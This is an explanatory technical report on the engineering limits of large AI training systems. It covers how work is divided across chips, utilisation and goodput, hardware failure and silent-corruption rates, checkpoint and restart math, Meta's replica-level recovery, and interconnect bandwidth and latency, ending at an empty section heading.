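# Physical and engineering limits on the size of a single AI training or inference system

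## How thousands of chips work as one system

A large AI model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, the developer sets those numbers by running the model on huge amounts of text and other data and repeatedly correcting its errors. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. Both need more arithmetic and memory than a single processor offers, so developers spread the work over thousands of processors and link them tightly enough to behave like one machine. The size of such a machine is limited because parts break, signals take time to travel, and a large site needs as much electricity as a city. These limits affect how much computing power one organisation can put behind one AI effort.

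In the tutorial *The Life of a Token*, Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) explain why one processor is not enough. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters fill 200 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes each, and training often takes four to ten times as much memory in total, because the processor must also keep intermediate results. One processor would also be too slow. They roughly estimate that it would need more than three years to train a far smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers now train on many times that much text.

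### From chip to site

The basic unit is the chip, meaning here a processor specialised for AI, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) describes a training system built from GB300 chips, each with about 298 GB of fast memory. Each server holds four chips, and 72 chips make up a scale-up domain, the small group of chips, often one rack, connected by the fastest links. Each chip has 900 GB per second of bandwidth (the amount of data a link carries per second) to the rest of its domain. Its bandwidth to chips outside the domain is nominally only 100 GB per second, and much of the design of large training systems follows from this difference.

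*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes training at Meta on a network in which switches connect racks into zones, zones into a building, and nearby buildings to one another. A cluster is a set of chips networked closely enough to work on one job. According to the paper, a cluster of more than 100,000 chips inevitably spans several buildings.

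A site is one data center campus. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such campuses through satellite images and permits, treats neighbouring buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart. A site is not necessarily a cluster, because its buildings may not be networked together.

### One training step

In each training step, the model processes one batch of data, typically one to ten million tokens, and its weights change once.

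A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the chips run the tokens through the model's layers in order, mostly as large matrix multiplications. The last layer predicts the next token at every position, and the chips then use a formula to score how far the predictions were from the real text. In the backward pass, the chips work from the last layer to the first and calculate a gradient for each weight, which is how the error would change if that weight moved slightly. A batch rarely fits into memory at once, so the chips usually process it in portions and add up the gradients as they go.

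Next comes the gradient exchange. Several copies of the model have each worked on different data, and the chips must combine what the copies have found, through an operation called an all-reduce: every participant contributes its numbers and receives the total. Then each copy applies the same weight update. In its simplest form, for R copies with gradients g₁ to g_R, the update is

new weight = old weight − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_R) / R

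where η is a small number that sets how far the weights move. Practical methods also keep running averages of past gradients, which is one reason why training needs so much more memory than the weights alone.

Most large systems use synchronous training, in which all chips must finish a step before any can start the next. The slowest chip therefore determines how long each step takes, and one failed chip can stop the whole job. Salpekar and colleagues report that a normal step takes about 20 seconds at around 100,000 chips.

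### Four ways to divide the work

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Falcon-180B, a language model with 180 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 4,096 chips arranged as 64 × 8 × 8, where each factor represents a different way to divide the work.

The 64 refers to data parallelism, which splits the batch among 64 replicas. Each replica is a group of chips that holds one full copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. Replicas work independently for most of the step and need to communicate only once, to exchange gradients. That exchange is large because there is one gradient for every parameter. At two bytes each, the gradients for a model this size total 360 GB per replica.

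Each replica has 64 chips, which pipeline parallelism divides into eight stages by splitting the stack of layers. The first stage holds the first eighth of the layers, and each stage sends its results to the next. In the backward pass, gradients travel the other way. Pipeline parallelism requires communication only between adjacent stages, but it does so for every portion of data. Its drawback is that if the data moves through as a single portion, only one of the eight stages works at a time while the others sit idle. Engineers therefore split the data into m smaller portions and feed them in one after another. If the stages are equally fast, a pass takes m + 7 time slots, and each stage works in m of them. With 32 portions, each stage is busy for 32 of 39 slots, or 82% of the time.

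Tensor parallelism accounts for the last factor of eight. It splits each layer across the eight chips in a stage, so each chip holds a slice of every large matrix and computes a partial result. The chips must combine these partial results before the calculation can continue. This usually takes two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. For a small model on eight chips, Avesani and colleagues calculate one exchange every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass. At that rate, latency (the delay before the first bit of a message arrives, however short the message) matters as much as bandwidth, and engineers normally keep tensor parallelism inside a server or a scale-up domain.

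After all three divisions, each chip holds one sixty-fourth of the model, about 2.8 billion parameters. Their weights take up less than 6 GB.

The example does not include expert parallelism, which works only for mixture-of-experts models. Each mixture-of experts layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. If different chips hold different experts, each of these layers needs two exchanges per pass, one to send the tokens to their experts and one to return the results. Mixture-of-experts models are now common. Reflection's Beam model has 501.3 billion parameters and 256 experts, but only 23.4 billion parameters are active for each token, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack for the main job and split layers and experts only across chips in the same rack, which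 are connected by fast links.

Real systems do not always fit these definitions neatly. For example, many no longer store a whole set of weights in every data-parallel replica. Each chip keeps a fraction and collects the rest from other chips just before they are used in a layer. This saves much memory, but according to Fan and colleagues it requires one and a half times the traffic of the plain gradient exchange, repeated for each portion of data. Chips that communicate more often should still be placed closer together. Meta keeps all the chips of a replica in one zone or building and lets only the gradient exchange between replicas cross between buildings.

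### Utilisation and goodput

Two easily confused percentages describe how much useful work a cluster does. A job can score high on one and low on the other.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate that goes into the model's own calculations. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) writes it, in essence, as

utilisation = F × R / P

where F is the number of arithmetic operations the model needs per token, R the number of tokens a chip processes per second, and P the chip's peak rate. A common approximation for F is six operations per active parameter: two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For Beam that makes about 140 billion operations per token. Reflection reports 21% utilisation when training ran steadily on 6,144 chips, which works out at roughly 3,400 tokens per second for each chip.

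The choice of P can change the result a lot. Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, so they have a different peak for each number format. Fan and colleagues reached 1,060 trillion operations per second per chip, mostly with 8-bit numbers. That is 42% of the 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion, but 21% of the 8-bit peak, which is about twice as high. Utilisation figures from different developers are comparable only if the peak rate and the counting rules match.

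Goodput is the share of allocated chip time spent on training steps whose results survive failures and restarts. A step's results are lost if the job crashes before saving them in a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which the run can resume. Goodput was 77.0% over the 21.9 days of Beam's main training run. That figure includes as lost time 1.7 days in which Reflection used the cluster for other purposes; without them, goodput would be about 83%. It rose to 92.3% in the last fifth of the steps, after fixes.

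The same run shows that a loss can appear in only one of the two measures. After a restart, Beam's training took a median of 34 minutes to reach 90% of normal utilisation. The slow steps counted fully towards goodput if they were kept, because the chips were making lasting progress, but they lowered average utilisation from 21% to 18%. Multiplying 18% by the 77% goodput gives a rough overall yield of 14%, which is the share of the chips' theoretical arithmetic capacity over those three weeks that went into steps that were kept.

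Some authors use "goodput" more broadly. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues at Google, 2025) uses it for the product of three fractions: the share of the fleet's chip time that goes to jobs with all their chips available at once, the share of that time that yields saved progress, and how close the program then comes to its ideal speed. The second fraction is close to goodput as defined here, and the third is related to utilisation.

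### Ceilings, losses and costs

"Limit" can mean a hard ceiling, falling efficiency or rising cost, and the difference matters for any forecast.

The clearest candidate for a hard ceiling, a size that no number of extra chips can exceed, is the latency wall. This is the largest training run that can finish in a fixed time. Training steps must run one after another and each takes a minimum time, so only a limited number fit into, say, three months. In Epoch AI's analysis, developers can exceed bandwidth limits if they accept poor utilisation, but they cannot exceed the latency wall this way. The ceiling depends on the training method and hardware, and larger batches or faster links would raise it.

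As efficiency falls, each added chip contributes less than the one before. Fan and colleagues measured this in two ways. When they tripled both the number of chips, from 4,096 to 12,288, and the batch size, each chip kept 98.2% of its speed. When they doubled the chips from 6,144 to 12,288 but left the batch unchanged, each chip kept 91.7%, so twice the hardware did the work about 1.8 times as fast. The second test is harder because each chip has less to calculate between exchanges. Neither result suggests that a limit is near at this scale, although the largest clusters have far more than 12,288 chips.

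The rising cost of a larger system does not make its chips less efficient. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the capital cost of an AI data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of that, and land, buildings and utility works account for the rest. By this estimate, a developer with twice the budget can build a data center with twice the IT power.

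Failures normally only reduce a system's efficiency, but they can also limit its size. If a job crashed more often than it could restart and save new work, goodput would fall to zero and adding chips would not help.

### One job, one site, one project

Reports of "the largest AI system" often mix up the sizes of jobs, sites and projects. A job is one coordinated computation, such as a training run. A site is one campus, regardless of what runs on it. A project is one organisation's AI effort under single direction, across any number of sites.

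Meta's tests ran a single job on about 98,000 chips across several buildings. Anthropic's use of Amazon chips is an example of a project. In October 2025, *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company's Claude model was running on a million of them across three states. That number does not imply that a million chips ever worked on the same training step.

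The best public figures for sites are the estimates in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on November 6. They cover capacity already in operation, and several of these sites are still growing.

| Site | IT power (MW) | Range at a factor of 1.4 (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 741–1,452 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee (SpaceX) | 946 | 676–1,324 |
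| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 589–1,154 |

The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The last column matters because Epoch AI infers many of these values from visible cooling equipment or chip counts. It expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The three ranges overlap so much that the order is uncertain. The order may also have changed already, because an undated Epoch AI summary, probably more recent, lists Colossus 2 first with 1,246 MW.

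These sites do not necessarily run one job each, since operators can divide a site among many workloads or customers. The terms on which AI companies rent capacity are often secret. A site's capacity is therefore an upper limit for any job that stays within it, though a project can use more than one site. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the chips at that site are equivalent to about 818,000 of Nvidia's H100, a widely used older chip. That figure is roughly eight times the number of chips in Meta's tests, though the chip types differ.

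## Hardware failures and the time lost to them

A single AI chip rarely fails. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 to estimate one failure per 50,000 hours of chip time, or nearly six years of continuous work for one chip. A job on 100,000 of these chips would stop every half hour, because in synchronous training one failure halts all of them. The time lost depends on the failure rate, how much work each failure destroys and how long the job takes to restart. Restart time matters most for limits on system size, because it can cap a job's output no matter how many chips it has.

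### Why larger jobs fail more often

Suppose each chip fails at random at a constant rate λ, so that it survives a time t with probability e^(−λt). A job on N chips keeps running only if every one of them survives. If the failures are independent, the probability of that is e^(−λt) multiplied by itself N times, or e^(−Nλt). This is the same curve with Nλ in place of λ, which means that

mean time to failure = 1/(Nλ)

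Doubling the number of chips doubles the failure rate, so the average time between failures halves. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, describes the same proportional fall. *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (Graziani, Lusch and Messer, 2026) recommends stating failure rates per unit of use, because risk depends on the number of chips multiplied by hours. A job on 1,000 servers for one hour has the same risk of failure as a job on 500 servers for two hours. If λ is the failure rate per chip-hour, 1/λ is the average number of chip-hours per failure.

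The failure rate has to cover everything a chip depends on, including its cables. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each network link lasts five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 chips will have its first link failure in less than half an hour.

Some interruptions do not follow the 1/N rule, since a software bug can stop a small job as easily as a large one. Engineers also restart jobs on purpose to change code or data. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 9,582 such restarts in three months on the company's training platform, 17% of all incidents.

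### Measured rates

Over 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) analysed 11 months of data from RSC-1 and RSC-2, two Meta clusters of older A100 chips. The newest figure for a large system is 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, which Salpekar and colleagues report for a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 chips. The conversions below assume eight chips per server, the usual number for these chips.

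| Job or cluster | Published rate | Chip-hours per failure | Time between failures at 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSC-1 (about 16,000 chips) | 6.50 per 1,000 server-days | 30,000 | 18 minutes |
| Llama 3 (16,384 chips) | 419 in 54 days | 50,000 | 30 minutes |
| RSC-2 (about 8,000 chips) | 2.34 per 1,000 server-days | 82,000 | 49 minutes |
| Meta's later job (about 32,000 chips) | 2.3 per 1,000 server-days | 83,000 | 50 minutes |

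Kokolis and colleagues report a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 chips in the research clusters, and 1.8 hours for jobs on 16,384. These figures do not seem to fit the 1/N rule, because the number of chips rises by a factor of 16 but the time falls only by a factor of 4.4.

The two figures are not based on the same calculation. The 1.8 hours is a projection from RSC-1's average rate of 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days, which would give about 29 hours at 1,024 chips. The paper gives 7.9 hours for 1,024-chip jobs without explaining the difference. It also gives around 10 hours for jobs on about 4,000 chips, which roughly fits the average rate but cannot be right if jobs a quarter of that size fail every 7.9 hours. The 7.9-hour figure is therefore inconsistent with the other two. Observed times on RSC-1 closely matched the rule's projections for jobs on 4 to 512 servers.

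At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, the 100,000-chip job should fail about every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues say it fails every 18 minutes. They call this figure an estimate in one place and production data in another, and they do not show the calculation. A likely source is RSC-1's rate of 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days, which gives one failure every 18.0 minutes for the 98,304 chips, or 12,288 servers, in Meta's large test. If so, the figure describes an older research cluster and overstates the failure rate of Meta's newer hardware by a factor of nearly three. A network that spans several buildings might also add failures that the 32,000-chip job did not have, but the paper does not make that argument.

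### What breaks

Salpekar and colleagues sort the 678 unexpected interruptions of the 32,000-chip job by cause.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips' high-bandwidth memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices on the server's internal connection (PCIe) | 122 | 18.0% |
| Timeouts in communication between chips | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty computation on a chip | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
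| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Operating-system faults | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| Other or unknown | 20 | 2.9% |

Hardware caused 78% of these interruptions, the same share that *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites for Llama 3. The mix of hardware causes has changed, however. Faulty computation was the leading cause at Meta until engineers fixed specific faults and became quicker to isolate malfunctioning chips. PCIe devices, once a negligible cause, became the second most common, partly because of a firmware bug in storage drives. Memory may remain a problem as chips carry more of it. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a production study that found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip on H100s with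 96 GB as on A100s with 40 GB.

The failure rate depends partly on maintenance. On RSC-1 it varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days within a year, as driver bugs came and went and a few servers developed bad network links. Kokolis and colleagues also looked for "lemons", servers that pass the health checks but keep causing failures. They found 40 across the two clusters, 1.2% of the servers in one and 1.7% in the other. Removing them cut the share of large jobs that failed from 14% to 4%.

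Operators have to find a bad server before they can remove it, which is hard in a synchronous job because every chip stops when one does. A communication timeout shows that a chip waited too long for the others, but not which chip caused the delay. At ByteDance, failures with a clear error message took about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to locate, while one silent hang took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. Meta now has software that records which chips have joined each exchange and uses this to trace a delay back to its source. In tests with about 1,500 deliberately caused failures on jobs of a few hundred chips, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

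Some parts slow down without failing, and the whole job runs at their pace. *MCCL* cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average. A count of interruptions misses these losses because the job never stops. Meta's software looks for slow chips by measuring how long each chip spends in an exchange, because a slow chip joins last and spends the least time there.

### Silent data corruption

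A faulty chip can also return a wrong result without any error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption. During training, the all-reduce adds the gradients from all copies of the model, so one corrupted gradient enters every copy's weight update. Engineers cannot tell from the sum where the error came from.

Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 interruptions in Meta's table to seven servers, after investigations that took between several hours and several days each. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion, all within a single expert in one layer, suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers worked out which server held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. They have since built a test that runs the same training steps on many servers with all sources of randomness switched off. Healthy servers produce identical checkpoints,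 so a server with a different one is suspect.

Google's developers expected a silent error every week or two when they trained the first Gemini models, and Meta attributed six interruptions of Llama 3's training to silent errors, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Meta's figure works out to one per 3.5 million chip-hours. A later Meta job had about one numerical or silent error per 1.5 million chip-hours. At these rates, a system of 100,000 chips would have one every 15 to 35 hours. These rates include only the errors that somebody noticed.

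The damage varies a great deal. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) tested models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters and found brief spikes in the model's error, invalid numbers that spread through the calculation, and weights that drifted away from those of a clean run and stayed away. *TrainSDC* (2026) notes that some errors fade as training continues while others bias later updates and do lasting harm, so a large jump is not necessarily the worst outcome.

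The main defence is to repeat suspicious work. Altenbernd and colleagues flag potentially harmful updates and recompute the latest step, which limited the damage in their small models. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's production system immediately replays any step with odd metrics and compares checksums from each chip to find the faulty one. In earlier runs, finding it could take many hours and force the team to redo many steps. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) also describes a self-test built into the arithmetic units of the Ironwood chip to catch weak chips before they enter service. None of these methods shows how many errors still go undetected. An undetected error causes no delay, so it does not show up in goodput and could only appear as a worse model.

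### How often to save

For ordinary failures, the standard protection is the checkpoint. If saving one stops the job for a time c and the job saves at intervals of t, it loses the fraction c/t to saving. Failures come at a rate of Nλ, and on average each strikes halfway between two checkpoints and destroys t/2 of work. The total share of time lost is therefore

L = c/t + Nλt/2

Frequent saving makes the first term large, and rare saving makes the second term large. To find the best interval, set the derivative to zero:

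−c/t² + Nλ/2 = 0, so t = √(2c/(Nλ))

At that interval the two terms are equal and the loss is √(2cNλ). Operators of scientific supercomputers have used versions of this formula for decades.

Epoch AI estimates that a Llama 3 training job with 16,384 chips, one failure per 50,000 chip-hours and about 2.5 seconds per checkpoint should save about every four minutes and would lose 2.1% of its time. The loss grows with the square root of the number of chips, so the same model on 100,000 chips would lose about 5%. Graziani and colleagues show that the loss grows faster if each chip has a fixed amount of data to save and all the chips write to one shared store. Saving time and the loss then both rise in proportion to the number of chips.

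Epoch AI then estimates the cluster size at which checkpointing stops working, which it defines as the point where the job fails as often as it can write a checkpoint. For a model like Llama 3 with 2.5-second checkpoints, that size is about 70 million chips. If chips keep copies in one another's memory instead of writing to storage, a checkpoint takes 0.32 seconds and the limit rises to about 560 million. In Epoch AI's example of a 60-day run on 1,000 chips, failures would wipe out every copy once in 533 runs if there were two copies, and once in 2.3 billion runs if there were three. A larger cluster would normally train a larger model with more data to save, but it would also have more bandwidth to save it with. Accounting for both raises the limits to billions of chips or more. Few spare servers are needed, with fewer than 500 being enough for a million-chip cluster of 125,000 servers.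 Epoch AI concludes that hardware failures will not limit the scale of training in the near or medium term.

This is convincing for checkpointing. Even if the failure rate were ten times higher, the limits would remain far above the size of any existing cluster. But the formula leaves out the time the job needs to restart. Epoch AI lists recovery as one of three sources of time lost to failures and estimates that it took roughly five minutes for Llama 3. With a failure every three hours, recovery takes up 2.7% of the run, more than the 2.1% that the formula counts.

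### The restart-time ceiling

Let R be the time from a failure until the job is training again. Assume that it then runs for 1/(Nλ) on average before the next failure, and ignore checkpoint costs. One full cycle lasts 1/(Nλ) + R, and the useful share of it is

goodput = 1/(1 + NλR)

Multiplying by N gives the job's output, measured as the number of never-failing chips that would do the same work:

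output = N/(1 + NλR)

For a small job this is almost N. As N grows, the 1 in the denominator matters less, and the output levels off at 1/(λR). *Checkpointing vs. Migration for Post-Petascale Machines* (2009) uses a formula of the same form for scientific computers.

Ten minutes is a realistic restart time at this scale, as Meta's measurements below show. With restarts that long and one failure per 30,000 to 50,000 chip-hours, a system's output can never exceed the equivalent of 180,000 to 300,000 chips. At Meta's later rate of one failure per 83,000 chip-hours, the limit would be about 500,000 chips.

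| Chips in the job | Output at 30,000 chip-hours per failure | At 50,000 | At 83,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 64,000 | 75,000 | 83,000 |
| 300,000 | 113,000 | 150,000 | 187,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 153,000 | 231,000 | 332,000 |
| No limit | 180,000 | 300,000 | 498,000 |

Adding chips brings diminishing returns long before a system reaches the ceiling. At one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, growing from 300,000 chips to a million adds 700,000 chips but only 81,000 chips' worth of useful work.

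This calculation is optimistic in ignoring failures during a restart. Graziani and colleagues work out the expected restart time when every such failure sends the restart back to the beginning. In the notation used here, it is (e^(NλR) − 1)/(Nλ). With an average running time of 1/(Nλ) between restarts, goodput is e^(−NλR). Output then peaks when N equals 1/(λR) and falls beyond that, instead of levelling off. With a 10-minute restart, the best size would be 180,000 to 300,000 chips, which would produce only as much as 66,000 to 110,000 chips running without interruption.

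Salpekar and colleagues use a different calculation for their 98,304 chips. They take a failure every 18 minutes, subtract 10 minutes for recovery and get a goodput of 8/18, or 44%. This treats the 18 minutes as the clock time from one failure to the next, including recovery. If 18 minutes is instead the average running time before a failure, each cycle lasts 28 minutes and goodput is 18/28, or 64%. The true figure is probably closer to 64%. Even if failures continue at the same rate during recovery, some occur while the job is already down, so subtracting a full 10 minutes for each one counts some of the downtime twice. The formula that allows for interrupted restarts avoids this and gives 57%. Kokolis and colleagues also use an approximation that subtracts recovery time, but they say it is valid only when recovery takes much less time than the average gap between failures, and 10 minutes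 is not much less than 18.

The result depends more on the assumed failure rate than on the formula. Scaling up the failure rate of Meta's own 32,000-chip job gives a failure every 50 minutes at 100,000 chips, and even the subtractive method then gives 80%. At the same rate per chip, failures would come every 18 minutes only at about 280,000 chips. Conventional restarts may therefore work better at 100,000 chips than the 44% suggests, but the problem returns at roughly three times that size.

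### Shorter restarts

Since the ceiling is 1/(λR), halving the restart time raises it as much as halving the failure rate. Salpekar and colleagues timed the parts of a restart at different scales. Returning all the chips to Meta's scheduler and requesting a new set could take up to five minutes, but keeping a few spares ready removes most of that delay. Setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds on 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds on 98,000. The time to load the software and the checkpoint hardly depended on scale. The first training step after a restart took several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the job had to compile code and fill its data queues. Most of these times were measured only once, because Meta did not have the resources to repeat tests of this size.

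The time for setting up connections grew faster than the number of chips. If total restart time grew in proportion to the number of chips, output would peak and then fall as chips were added, rather than level off. For example, if a restart took 10 minutes at 100,000 chips and there was one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, output would peak at about 170,000 chips, which would do the work of 87,000 running without interruption. This case is pessimistic, because the time for the other restart steps grows more slowly. However, these timings leave out the slow running that can follow a restart, as it did with Beam.

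ByteDance has cut restart times by keeping spare servers that have already passed health checks, and by changing the training code without setting up the job again. In tests on 16,384 chips, these methods made recovery up to about 11 times faster. Its system also saves a checkpoint at every step, which takes less than 0.9% of training time. Over three months on 9,600 chips, the system reached a goodput of up to 97%.

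Many failures crash the training program but leave the chip usable, for example when a small region of memory goes bad. At ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs. Kim and colleagues designed a system, Leto, to avoid most of the restart. In their test on 64 chips, recovery without Leto took 88 seconds even with spares and checkpoints in memory, including 53 seconds to repeat lost work. Leto keeps the model's current weights in memory that survives a crash, and has a second copy of the program waiting on the same chip. On up to 72 chips, it recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best existing systems. In a simulation of 131,072 chips with such a failure every 10 minutes, training was productive more than 95% of the time. Leto still needs ordinary checkpoints whenever the hardware itself has to be replaced.

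### Training on without the failed part

Meta's remedy is to restart only the replica containing the failed chip instead of the whole job. In a test by Salpekar and colleagues, 98,304 H100 chips formed 12 replicas of 8,192 chips each. When a chip breaks, its replica leaves the job and restarts while the other 11 continue training.

The gradient exchange between replicas is the difficult part, because Nvidia's standard communication library, NCCL, requires a fixed list of participants, and changing the list means setting up the connections again. Meta wrote its own all-reduce for this exchange. The servers' CPUs track which replicas are present, drop or rebuild connections, and determine whether to retry after an error, while the AI chips still move and add the data. In most tests, the bandwidth of Meta's all-reduce was within a few per cent of NCCL's.

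After a failure, the job goes through the following steps:

1. The surviving replicas notice that data has stopped arriving. The system waits 60 seconds, about three normal steps, before it treats a chip as failed.
2. Within each surviving replica, a lead chip asks the others whether they completed the gradient exchange. If all of them did, the replica updates its weights and moves on. Otherwise it discards the gradients and tries the step again. This keeps every replica consistent internally, though some may now be a step behind.
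3. Training continues with 11 replicas. Meanwhile, the failed one gets a replacement for the broken part and starts up again.
4. When it is ready to return, all replicas report which step they are about to train. Say that the healthy ones are at step 100 and the returning one is at step 96. It copies the weights from the end of step 99 from a healthy replica while the others train step 100.
5. At the end of step 100, the returning replica contributes a gradient of zero. Adding zero does not change the sum, so it receives the same total as everyone else, applies the same update to the same weights and starts step 101 as a full member.

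In many replicated systems, the other replicas keep updating while a new one catches up, and the zero gradient solves this problem. The new replica does not have to redo the work it missed. It only has to copy the weights in less time than the others take to finish a step, which it can usually do.

Meta tested this once at full scale, by killing one replica and letting it rejoin. The chips ran at the same speed before the failure, while only 11 replicas were running, and after the replica returned. The stall was longer than planned. Detecting the failure, reorganising and repeating the lost step took about three minutes, and the replica's return added about 100 seconds, mainly because its first step was slow. The engineers traced 90 seconds of the first delay to a bug and to a system that smooths changes in power use. They fixed the bug and worked out how to avoid the other delay, but had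 not repeated the test. Their headline figure, a cut in the total stall from 10 minutes to 3, relies on both fixes.

From that figure they calculate a rise in goodput from 44% to 80%. In every 18 minutes, the job runs at full strength for 8, stands still for 3 and runs with 11 of 12 replicas for the remaining 7:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

The 11/18 printed in the paper is presumably a misprint for 11/12, since it would give only 68%. With the stall of about 4.7 minutes that Meta measured, the result is 72%. If failures come every 50 minutes, the method would raise goodput from 80% to about 93%.

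Meta has settled on 10 to 20 replicas, so a missing replica removes between 5% and 10% of the job's computing power. If one of 12 replicas is missing for 7 minutes in every 18, the average loss is 3%. Smaller replicas would reduce this loss, but each chip would need more memory because fewer chips would hold the model and its training state. Meta already moves part of that state to the servers' ordinary memory to make room on the chips.

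Missing replicas could also affect the quality of the model, because each step then learns from less data. Meta tested this on 256 chips, using mixture-of-experts models with three billion active parameters and a dataset of 500 billion tokens. In the harshest setting, three replicas at a time were missing for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps. The models' error fluctuated more in the short term, but Meta could reduce this by lowering the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the share of healthy replicas. By the end, neither the error nor the scores on four separate evaluation sets differed visibly from the run without failures. The models in the full-scale test had several trillion parameters, and Meta's engineers say it is questionable whether the result carries over to them. Repeating full-length runs at that scale would be too expensive for almost anyone.

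If the method works as intended, each failure stalls the whole job for 3 minutes instead of 10, which raises the limit of 1/(λR) from 180,000–300,000 chips to between 600,000 and one million. If a project grows by adding replicas of 8,192 chips, the share of replicas under repair at any moment stays roughly constant, at 3% to 5%. Most of the remaining stall is spent waiting. The 60-second timeout accounts for a third of the stall, and Meta plans to replace it with the faster diagnostic software it already has.

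Google has used a similar approach in production. *Gemini 2.5* reports that when part of the system fails, training continues on fewer chips after a loss of tens of seconds, down from 10 minutes or more, and runs at about 97% of normal speed until the failed part returns. A 30-second stall would put the ceiling at 3.6 to 6 million chips. Goodput was 93% for Gemini 2.5, which trained on several groups of 8,960 chips in more than one data center. Jouppi and colleagues give 97% for the first Gemini models at a smaller scale.

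## Moving data between chips in one cluster

Even when nothing has failed, chips spend part of each training step waiting for data from other chips. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied five production jobs on 384 to 1,664 chips at an unnamed company. Communication took up to 20% of each step in one job and up to 55% in another. The time lost depends heavily on how much data has to travel over slower links, because bandwidth falls and latency rises with distance from the chip.

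### From chip memory to other buildings

The table below lists Nvidia's bandwidth figures for its current Rubin chip and latencies from slightly older hardware. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical latency inside a scale-up domain. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) reports the other two latencies, measured on GB200 chips.

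| Path | Bandwidth per chip, both directions together | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| Chip to its own memory | 19.2 TB/s | – |
| Chip to chip in one scale-up domain | 3 TB/s | a few hundred nanoseconds |
| Chip to chip under one network switch | 0.45 TB/s | 5.1 microseconds |
| Chip to chip across two layers of switches | 0.45 TB/s | 6.5 microseconds |

Bandwidth drops by a factor of six to seven when data leaves the chip, and again when it leaves the scale-up domain. Crossing a second layer of switches makes little further difference. In the GB200 tests, large transfers reached about 770 gigabits per second (Gb/s) on both network paths, or 96% of the nominal 800 Gb/s (100 GB per second in each direction). Most of the 5.1 microseconds is fixed processing time in the network hardware at either end.

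Meta's network extends much further, and latency rises with each level. Salpekar and colleagues report that, compared with a message within a rack, a message takes 7 times as long to reach another rack in the same zone, 15 times as long to reach another zone, and 30 times as long to reach another building. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), an earlier Meta paper, has the same figures.

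Bandwidth between zones is also scarce in Meta's network, where the links between them are oversubscribed at 1:2.8. If every chip sent as much data as it could to other zones, each would get only 36% of its normal network bandwidth. The same ratio applies between buildings. Oversubscription reduces the number of switches and cables needed, and it doesn't slow communication as long as few chips use the shared links at once.

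Long delays also make it harder to use a link's full bandwidth. To keep the link busy, the sender must have an amount of data in transit equal to the bandwidth multiplied by the delay. A link of 100 GB per second with a delay of 10 microseconds needs one megabyte (MB) in transit. At ten times the delay it needs 10 MB, and Meta's engineers have to avoid sending so much at once that it congests the network.

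### The size of the scale-up domain

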